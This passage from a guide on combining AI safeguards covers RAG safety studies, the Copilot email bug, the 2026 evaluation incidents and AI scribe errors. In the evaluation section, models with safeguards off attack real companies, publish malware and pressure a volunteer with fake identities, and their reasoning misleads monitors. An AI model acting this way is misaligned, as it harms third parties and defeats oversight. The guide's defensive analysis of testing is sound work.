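To measure the overlap, the hospital can run the filter and the model separately on the same emergency messages and count how many each misses and how many both miss. The 2,300 messages that the firm needed to test compression would be enough for a useful estimate. The model would miss about 46 of them. The filter would miss two or three of those 46 if the errors were independent, and about 18 if the overlap were 40%. With 300 messages, the model would miss only about six. Even then, two or more filter misses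 among those six would be a warning, because independent errors would produce that result only about 3% of the time.

The test messages must include the groups that the training data left out. If the hospital in this example tested only English messages, it would find that the model misses 0.4% of emergencies and the filter misses 4%, with almost no overlap. It would then expect about 17 emergencies in 100,000 to get past both, when the true figure is 816.

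If the filter and the model miss many of the same emergencies, a filter that makes different errors from the model may help more than one that makes fewer errors. A crude list of danger words in several languages might miss 10% of emergencies, twice as many as the current filter. But if its errors were independent of the model's, only 200 emergencies would get past both, compared with 800 with the current filter.

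Filters differ in what they catch. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) ran three filters on five language models' replies to harmful questions. Meta's LlamaGuard flagged 14.8% of the replies about fraud and WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged 16.2%, but Google's ShieldGemma flagged only 0.2%. Fraud isn't one of the four kinds of content ShieldGemma checks. It flagged 33.0% of the replies about chemical weapons, more than either of the others. Agreement between each pair of filters ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A team shouldn't use such scores to judge whether filters back each other up, because a harmful reply that both filters miss counts as agreement.

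### Adding a document search

Many companies add retrieval to a model, as the hospital does with its guideline search. Researchers call this *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. People might expect a model that answers from a trustworthy library to be at least as safe as the same model without retrieval.

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions. They asked each question without documents, and again with the five most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia and an instruction to use only those. A classifier judged whether the replies were safe. Eight models gave many more unsafe replies with documents. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe replies rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

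An and colleagues also had two AI models judge the documents, to check whether dangerous information in Wikipedia could explain the unsafe replies. Only 5.3% of the sets of five paragraphs contained a harmful answer. The table shows how often some of the models gave unsafe replies.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
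| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe documents made unsafe replies much more likely, but they were rare, so about 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe replies occurred when the documents were safe. In some of these, the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a passage about police using GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In others, it added dangerous details from its own training, despite the instruction to use only the documents. Gemma-7B's good result is partly due to excessive refusal, since it also refused 22.2% of harmless questions when it had documents.

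Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated the possible causes more carefully. They used 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, and they chose the documents themselves, so search quality couldn't affect the result. They tested five open models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, under four conditions. The table gives the percentage of harmful questions that each model answered correctly.

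| Model | No documents | Answer in the documents | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

A correct answer isn't always harmful, so the researchers also counted the replies that at least two of the three filters flagged. By this measure too, every model was least safe when the documents contained the answer. When the documents covered the same topic but didn't contain the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe as without documents, or safer. Phi became slightly less safe, and Qwen clearly less safe. In one case, Qwen refused a question about spreading a chemical agent when it had no documents. Given documents on the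 topic, it replied that they didn't contain the answer, then listed the steps anyway.

This partly contradicts the 2025 result, in which safe documents made most models less safe. The two studies used different models and judges, and some documents in the earlier study may have contained the answer in neutral wording that the AI judges considered safe. The newer study ran each test only once, and neither study included the instructions and filters that a company would normally add. But both found that a model's safety without documents doesn't reliably predict its safety with them. Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents and the least safe when the documents contained the answer.

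The models gave the safest replies when they had unrelated documents, partly because they often responded that the documents didn't contain the answer. But if the hospital's assistant declines a question about fatal doses only because no guideline mentions them, it may answer once someone adds a guideline on poisoning. When their documents contained the answer, Ministral and Qwen gave more harmful replies to questions about suicide and self-harm, which a hospital can expect to receive.

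The hospital could copy this experiment's design by asking the same questions with the search off, with a guideline that contains the dangerous detail, with guidelines on the same subject that omit it, and with unrelated guidelines. It should also remeasure the model's 2% miss rate with the search on, because a search for chest pain might return a page about indigestion, which could lead the model to miss the emergency.

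### Adding tools and further agents

A system with several tools can also fail because it acts before all of them have finished. Suppose the assistant should wait for both the guidelines and the filter's decision before drafting a reply. If the software starts drafting as soon as either arrives, it may draft an ordinary reply to a patient's emergency while the filter is still working. Testing the search tool and the filter separately would not reveal this failure.

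Spera measured how often this kind of mistake occurs by replaying recorded tasks with two planning programs. The simpler program treats each prerequisite as sufficient by itself. On recordings in which tools finished at different times, it started too early in 38.2% of the cases that needed several prerequisites. Spera's own planner never did, but it can't start a step early by design, so its perfect score adds little information. The 38.2% is also not an estimate of how often commercial products make the mistake, since their programs may wait properly. A team can test its own product by delaying each tool in turn and checking that no step that needs the tool starts before it finishes.

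Each additional agent creates more combinations to consider. Six agents form 15 pairs and 20 groups of three. In Spera's model, capabilities only add to what a system can do, so if the whole group is safe, every smaller group is safe too. A team therefore needs to check only the pooled capabilities of all six. This check can find dangerous combinations of abilities, but removing a filter makes the hospital's system less safe. The hospital still has to test what happens when a safeguard is missing or slow.

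Search agents, which decide for themselves what to look up, may behave differently from a model that receives a fixed set of documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that the content of the documents mattered a great deal, but they cite a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues in which search agents became less safe largely regardless of what they retrieved. A hospital that replaces its guideline search with a search agent should therefore not rely on tests of the old system.

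### Confidential emails in Microsoft's Copilot

In early 2026, safeguards failed to work together in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which answers employees' questions using their emails and documents. A company can label an email as confidential and set a policy that keeps Copilot away from it, but in January Microsoft found that Copilot was summarising some labelled emails anyway. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026), the problem affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders but apparently not the inbox. Microsoft attributed it to a coding error and began releasing a fix in early February.

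ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, and that "our access controls and data protection policies remained intact". A notice about the bug appeared on an IT support dashboard at NHS England. According to a BBC report cited in *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (Shrivastava, 2026), the NHS said that only the people who wrote the emails could still see them and that the bug had not exposed patient data.

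The harm therefore seems to have been limited. But even intact policies could fail in two folders, because Copilot didn't apply them there. Copilot's code contained an error, so this isn't an example of Spera's theorem, in which every part works correctly. It still shows why a test has to check whether the software applies the policy. A company could put a labelled email in every folder and ask Copilot to summarise each one, since a test that used only the inbox would probably have missed the error.

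*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a related problem that can occur without an error in the code. Microsoft says that Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see. But many employees can see far more than anyone intended, for example through sites once shared with the whole company. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that the people who built permission systems assumed the effort of searching would deter curious people. An AI agent can search everything quickly and without tiring, so connecting one makes that assumption false even though no permission has changed.

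Bargury's company sells software for monitoring AI agents, so he has an interest in drawing attention to the problem. But Microsoft also calls such oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot. Before a company turns Copilot on for everyone, it can log in with an ordinary employee's account and ask about colleagues' salaries or the next round of redundancies.

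## Agreeing test conditions with an outside evaluator

Companies often hire outside specialists to test a system. The developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the computers, and somebody writes the instructions. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed that these parts had been mismatched in tests run by the Israeli security company Irregular. During the tests, their models broke into the systems of real organisations unconnected to the tests.

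### Safeguards off, connection open

The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a made-up company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The developers wanted to know what their models could do for a criminal, so they switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, kept their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that normally prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that running models this way is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained.

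The developer's decision therefore assumed that the models were contained, but the evaluator controlled whether they were. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected. According to Anthropic, neither company knew this until late July.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of an isolated test and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's failure was of a different kind, but the disclosure prompted it to begin a review on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By 24 July, it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The incidents involved six runs, four of which attacked the same company and counted as one incident.

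In those four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, whose name happened to match a real website. It attacked the real company instead and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another scenario, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding the company was real. Two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its report.

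Anthropic's first review missed a set of *transcripts* (records of what a model wrote and did in each run), which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

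| Developer | Model | When it happened | When the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | 9 September |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model | April onwards | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Not named | Not stated | 4 August |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | Not stated | 5 August |
| Google | Gemini | May | September |

OpenAI (2026) describes a case much like Anthropic's first one, in which a model attacked a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. Reuters (2026) reported that Meta attributed its case to an error by Irregular. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the model also changed the company's internal systems. Google's model entered three companies' systems, according to a press report quoted by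 the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

### Conflicting explanations

Anthropic says each of its first three incidents arose in a different fictional scenario, but Irregular's post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, traces all the customers' disclosures to one underlying issue in a single scenario. It focuses on the fictional company's name, which matched that of a real website. Irregular normally checks that nobody is using such a name, but the check missed the website, which was little known. The instructions gave the internal addresses of the simulated target, and in the vast majority of runs the models stayed inside the simulation.

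The matching name explains why models from several developers attacked the same website, but not the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 targets. The open connection is the factor common to all four of Anthropic's incidents.

The two accounts could both be true if one wrong network setting affected several scenarios, but Irregular doesn't say this. Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, which would be enough if only one scenario was faulty. But if several scenarios shared the setting, each customer would need to know which of its past tests had used it.

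Anthropic calls the cause both a "misunderstanding" and a "misconfiguration". If the two companies misunderstood each other, they need a clearer written agreement, but if they agreed on a sealed environment and somebody set it up wrongly, they need a way to catch such mistakes.

Bloomberg reports that at a conference in London in early November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, and said there had been a misunderstanding because the isolation controls weren't set up as intended. According to Irregular's post-mortem, the typical turnaround for a round of at least thousands of simulations is 48 to 72 hours. Lahav also said the fix was "very straightforward" and took less than a day. If so, checking the setting beforehand would probably have been quick too.

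The post-mortem has drawn criticism for what it leaves out. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that the post-mortem is unsigned and gives few details of the repairs. It also reports that some security specialists faulted the companies for not designing their test environments securely. Bloomberg adds that Lahav published an 11,000-word essay in August that didn't address what had gone wrong either. In Irregular's defence, its audit was still under way, and it had waited for its customers to make their own disclosures first.

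Anthropic has also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models' behaviour, because the models had treated the real systems as part of the exercise in their written reasoning. By September it thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote. In a later analysis, it found that the models tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. An open connection made the attacks possible, but a more cautious model might not have carried them out.

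The explanations so far come mostly from companies with reputations to protect, but an independent account may settle some of this. Anthropic has signed an agreement to give METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* covers a METR report of 5 November on Anthropic's research, which is separate from the investigation of the incidents. METR doesn't appear to have published findings on the incidents yet, and Irregular's promised white paper on safer testing doesn't appear to be out either.

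### Reading transcripts or testing the connection

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but in general it only had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards. A sample is a poor way to find something this rare. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If later tests went wrong at the same rate, the number of randomly chosen transcripts that would give a 95% chance of including at least one attack is:

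n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 6/141,006) ≈ 70,000

The formula sets the chance that all n transcripts are harmless, (1 − 6/141,006)ⁿ, equal to 5%. At ten minutes per transcript, a person would need almost 12,000 hours to read all n. Ten minutes is optimistic, because the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Software can read faster, but it can miss a whole set of transcripts, as happened in Anthropic's first search.

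The open internet connection would have been much easier to find than the attacks, because it was there whether or not the model used it. An engineer can check for one before the run by logging in to the machine the model will use and trying to contact a server the developer owns. If the server records a visit, the environment isn't sealed and the test shouldn't start.

The engineer should try every likely route, including web pages, internet address lookups, and software download services. It's also worth running the same check on a machine that is supposed to be online, because a broken check would also report no connection. A pass applies only to the configuration tested, so the engineer has to repeat the check for each scenario and after each change.

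The developer and the evaluator should both check the test environment. The evaluator knows how it works, and the developer has switched off safeguards based on what the evaluator said about it. If only the evaluator checks, the developer is again relying on something it hasn't seen.

This check can't rule out that a capable model could open a new path, as OpenAI's agents did before they reached Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore asks outside evaluators to have the model look for ways out before the real test. The model should do this under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second isolated environment, and should stop and report if it finds a way out.

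### When the evaluator intends to allow internet access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately connected the agents to the internet to let them download tools, so a connection check would have found nothing wrong. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models in July. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations.

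Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

According to OpenAI, the prompt specified which simulated networks the agents could attack and listed several systems that were off limits, but it didn't specify how they could use the internet. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that AISI's technical report lists this omission among five possible factors, along with the disabled safeguards. In some runs, an error in the prompt also made the task look impossible unless the agents went outside the permitted area. The error can't fully explain their behavior, because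 agents sometimes went outside that area even with correct instructions.

AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and admits it didn't reconsider that decision quickly enough as models became more capable. Recording the decision in a register of assumptions, with a check due for each new model, would have given someone a reason to reassess the risk.

At AISI's rate of ten runs in 122, the same formula gives only about 35 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding an unauthorised action, so reading a sample would have been practical. But reviewers would have had to read it while the runs were still going to stop any of the actions. The actions began on 25 July, and AISI noticed them on 28 July only because its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. It then stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

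Clearer instructions would probably have helped, but Anthropic's experiments suggest they aren't enough. When its researchers reran Opus 4.7 from points in the transcripts and added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that the environment was real had little effect until the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model that had originally stopped by itself continued the attack in most reruns. So a developer can't count on a model to notice that a test has gone wrong and stop.

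### Whether realistic tests need the internet

Irregular argues that some tests lose their value without controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet. A dangerous model might look safe when tested offline, and the developer might then release it with too few safeguards. Lahav and AISI still think controlled access may be the best way to test some models. AISI now requires staff to justify access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default, and is building finer controls.

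By default, Anthropic gives the model no internet access during a test. When a test needs it, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to establish whether they can reliably detect and halt a model that exceeds its permitted scope. Those running the test should have to show this, because the people who run the attacked websites never agreed to take part.

How much internet access a test needs depends on what it measures. If agents only need tools, the evaluator can copy the tools into the environment beforehand or allow connections to a few named sites. The software METR uses for its evaluations has a strict isolation setting, and testers who need a connection can list the sites to allow. In late August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations.

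A list of permitted sites alone wouldn't have solved AISI's problem, because the agents made their most serious attempt on GitHub, a code-sharing site that is an obvious place to get tools. AISI would have had to let the agents download from the site but not post to it. A test of how well a model can research and deceive a victim is harder to run with such restrictions, because the evaluator would need to convincingly imitate both the internet and the people on it.

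The case for open access would be stronger with measurements. Irregular and AISI explain why a sealed test could underestimate a model, but neither gives a figure for how much. An evaluator could measure this by taking tasks that are safe to connect, running them with and without access, and comparing the scores. If the difference were small, there would be little reason to accept the risk of open access.

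### What the agreement should say

OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, isolation, monitoring, stop conditions and notification. Developers and evaluators can settle most of these terms in a few pages before a test begins.

The scope should list what the model may attack, what it may do and which networks it may use. It should also list which safeguards are off and who approved turning them off. After Meta's disclosure, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter to the company with questions about how it authorises reduced safeguards in tests.

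The model's prompt should state the same limits. Anthropic recommends writing them as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the connection turns out to be open, the instruction still makes sense, but the false claim gives the model a reason to treat real websites as simulated. Before the run, the evaluator should confirm that the task can be solved within the limits and that every fictional name is still unused. In two of Anthropic's incidents, the model turned to real systems after it couldn't reach its simulated target.

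Somebody also has to watch the test while it runs. Irregular says this is difficult because the model is supposed to be hacking, so ordinary security software flags nearly everything it does. But in a sealed environment, a monitor can treat any contact with an outside address, other than the model's own service, as a reason to stop, without having to judge whether the action is malicious.

Another advantage of monitoring the network is that traffic records contain no argument from the model that could mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that one type would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's argument that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour when the company tested them on the incidents.

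The stop conditions should trigger automatically where possible, and each company should name someone who can end the test without asking the other company. With a 48-hour deadline, staff may be reluctant to interrupt thousands of runs over one odd connection. The agreement can make stopping easier by extending the deadline whenever someone stops a test for safety.

Records of test runs matter most when someone discovers a fault months later. A commentary in SC Media, a security publication, recommends keeping a dated record of every run that lists the version of the environment, the network rules in force, the targets, the model and its safeguards. Like the handover record for a component, such a record ties the evidence to an exact version. The commentary also says customers should have the right to ask whether any of their past runs used a faulty configuration.

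SC Media would require the evaluator to report a serious fault in any environment that a customer has used, even if another customer's test revealed it. Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about the related one on 29 July. AISI detected its incident on 28 July but told OpenAI on 3 August. Investigators need time to establish the facts, but another developer may be running the same test in the meantime. They can first send a short warning that isolation may have failed, then provide the details later.

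A hospital can use the same kind of agreement on a smaller scale when it hires a security firm to test whether a cleverly worded message can make the assistant answer an emergency on its own. To measure the model by itself, the firm switches off the filter and the nurse's approval on a test copy. This is sound only if the copy can't send anything to a real patient. The entries below are invented.

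| Item | What the hospital and the firm agree |
|---|---|
| Scope | The firm may send invented messages to the test copy. It may not use the live queue, the booking system or any patient's record. |
| Safeguards switched off | The filter and the approval step, on the test copy only, for five days. The head of IT has approved this. |
| Isolation test | Each morning, the firm and the hospital separately try to send a reply from the copy to a phone that the hospital owns. If it arrives, testing doesn't start. |
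| Live monitoring | The hospital's network blocks and records every attempt by the copy to contact another system. |
| Stop conditions | Any such attempt ends the run. The engineer on duty at either organisation can end the whole test. |
| Records | The firm keeps the versions, settings, messages and times of every run for two years. |
| Notification | Each side reports a possible failure of isolation within four hours. The firm also reports faults that it finds while testing for other customers. |

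The isolation test takes a few minutes a day. It has to use a phone the hospital owns, because if the copy turns out to be connected, the reply will go to whoever has that number.

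## Fitting AI into vehicles and hospitals that already have safeguards

A company that adds AI to a car or a clinic may remove a safeguard for as long as the product is in use, sometimes without realising it was a safeguard. Testers also switch safeguards off, but they usually plan to switch them on again within days.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. The system was in control, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled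 by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects an unknown object. The software predicts that it will stay where it is. |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object. |
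| 2.6 | 45 mph | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will travel along the next lane. |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | She is now an unknown object, partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | She is a bicycle again, fully in the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins. |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The delay ends. The software sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually. |
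| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator starts to steer. She brakes only after the impact. |

Every time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. It also didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's trainers knew people did this and prepared operators for it, and the company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

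The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond.

### Three decisions that relied on the operator

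Volvo sold the XC90 with a system that warns the driver of a collision ahead and then brakes by itself, including for pedestrians. Volvo let Uber set up the car so that this system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies said this was because the systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for which command to obey if both systems tried to brake.

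Uber's own software was a weaker replacement. If preventing a collision required very hard or sudden braking, the software waited one second, because Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The operator could take over during that second, but the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software braked only if it could still prevent the collision within its limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

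Until autumn 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people, an operator and a second person who monitored the car's path on a laptop and noted unusual events. Uber then gave the operator a tablet that made taking notes easier, and removed the second person so that it could run more cars. The tablet took over the second person's official job, but a colleague in the next seat would probably also have noticed if the operator was watching television.

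Each decision had an understandable reason but left the operator as the main protection. Uber had evidence that operators weren't always watching. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, even though managers seldom checked the in-car video.

### What the disabled system might have done

After the crash, Volvo simulated its system with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

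These results may be slightly optimistic. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The NTSB also says that the system could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian, so a car travelling at 43 mph would still be going 15 mph. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the situation on a test track with a dummy and a standard XC90, and the car either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

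Removing Uber's one-second delay would have done much less by itself. The software could increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² every second. If it had started 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would have lost about:

½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or 8 mph

The car would still have hit the woman at about 35 mph instead of 39. Uber later raised this limit to 20 m/s² per second. With the new limit and the same maximum braking, 1.2 seconds of braking would have slowed the car to about 27 mph. These estimates ignore brake lag and the slightly longer time a slowing car takes to arrive, but they suggest that correcting only the delay would have left most of the problem in place.

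When Uber resumed tests on public roads in December 2018, it left Volvo's system on. Uber had changed the frequency of its own radars, and the two companies had agreed which system's braking command would take priority. They resolved the conflict that had justified switching off Volvo's system within nine months. Uber also removed the delay, put a second person back in each car, and fitted a camera that sounds a chime when the operator looks away. It limited its tests to 25 mph on a one-mile loop and reported no increase in false alarms at that speed.

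When the NTSB finished its report, US regulation was still largely voluntary, and developers could choose whether to send a safety self-assessment to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. A reply by NHTSA (2020) quotes the NTSB's recommendation that NHTSA place requirements on anyone who tests an automated driving system.

### Cruise's manoeuvre after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too, then pulled forward and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

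Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause of the accident. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted it. The taxi slowed slightly just before it hit the woman, and then its lidar lost track of her. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* says that the software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Reuters' *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* (2024) adds that the software also got the car's location wrong.

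Pulling over after a minor collision makes sense because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another collision. But it is safe only if nobody is under the car, and the software couldn't establish that. A human driver who had just hit somebody would probably have stopped and got out to look. When every taxi had a driver, nobody needed to list that check as a safeguard.

The software could have taken its own uncertainty into account. Suppose that dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until help arrives. The car should then pull over only if the chance that somebody is underneath is below 1 in 1,000. The chance was surely far higher, because the software had correctly tracked the woman before the first car hit her, and she then disappeared beside its own car, which had just recorded an impact. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*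 (2025) recommends this approach in general, arguing that systems that learn to recognise objects will never be perfect, so designers should make them act cautiously when they are unsure.

It is less clear whether a failure between teams caused the mismatch. One team at Cruise may have written the pull-over rule and another the software that judged impacts, but the reported findings cover only the components, not the people who made them. Cruise's relationship with its parent company, General Motors, is also unclear. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated Cruise's response, also had General Motors as a client. In its report, the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but did not mention any at General Motors.

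On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. According to Cruise, one of the department's reasons was that in a meeting the morning after the accident, the company hadn't disclosed that its car had dragged a pedestrian. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports a law firm's findings. Cruise's staff played officials a video of the dragging, or tried to, but didn't mention the dragging aloud, even though connection problems kept some officials from seeing the video. The law firm found no proof that they meant to mislead anyone. They seem to have made the same mistake as a supplier that sends a customer a long document and assumes someone has read the warning in it.

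The reported consequences for Cruise were mostly organisational. By January 2024, its chief executive had resigned, and the company had dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

### Medical notes without a recording

Many doctors now use an *AI scribe*, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. One component transcribes the speech and another summarises the transcript. For transcription, some products have used Whisper, a speech model that OpenAI lets anyone download. Its transcripts sometimes include sentences that nobody said.

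*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) examined transcripts of more than 13,000 short recordings. About 1% contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for instance because they added violence to what the speaker had said. Inventions were more common in recordings with long pauses. The recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research collection on a language disorder that often follows a stroke, so the rate in ordinary consultations could be quite different.

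Burke and Schellmann reported in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (2024) that more than 30,000 clinicians were using a scribe that the company Nabla had built on Whisper. OpenAI had advised against using Whisper where errors could affect important decisions. Nabla's scribe erased the recording, so nobody could compare the transcript with what the patient had said. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the reporters, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*, so the article and the study aren't independent of each other.

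Nabla disputes that its product shares Whisper's flaw. Raison and Humeau, in *How Nabla uses Whisper*, say that the company trained its own version of the model on 7,000 hours of medical conversations. Its software splits each draft note into separate facts and has a language model check them against the transcript and patient information. The clinician reviews the note while the visit is still fresh in memory. Raison and Humeau argue that storing every recording by default would cause more ethical and privacy problems than it would solve. Clinicians can keep the audio of a particular visit if their employer allows it and the patient consents.

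The privacy argument is reasonable, but the automatic check can't replace the recording. If the speech model adds a medicine nobody mentioned to the transcript, a note that repeats it may pass the check. The doctor's memory is then the last protection. A doctor who writes a note unaided also has no recording, but is unlikely to make this mistake. With a scribe, the doctor has to notice the mistake in a fluent draft, perhaps with the next patient waiting.

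Nabla also ran its model on the 187 recordings for which Whisper had invented text. *Assessing the reliability of Nabla's speech-to-text engine* (Raison and Humeau) reports that reviewers found no inventions. This is good evidence that the new model doesn't repeat those errors, but it may invent text on other recordings. To estimate the model's error rate, Nabla would need to test it on all 13,000 recordings or, better, on a random sample of real consultations.

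### Whisper and AI scribes in 2026

Two years later, Whisper still has the fault. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which one of Whisper's larger versions wrote text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.9% for the same version on their own test set. They reduced this to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal signals, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. These rates are for noise and music, so they don't measure how often Whisper invents text in a consultation, which is mostly speech.

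The fault may also spread to other products. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that developers have trained other speech models on Whisper's transcripts. A hospital should therefore ask what data a supplier's model was trained on, even if the supplier doesn't use Whisper.

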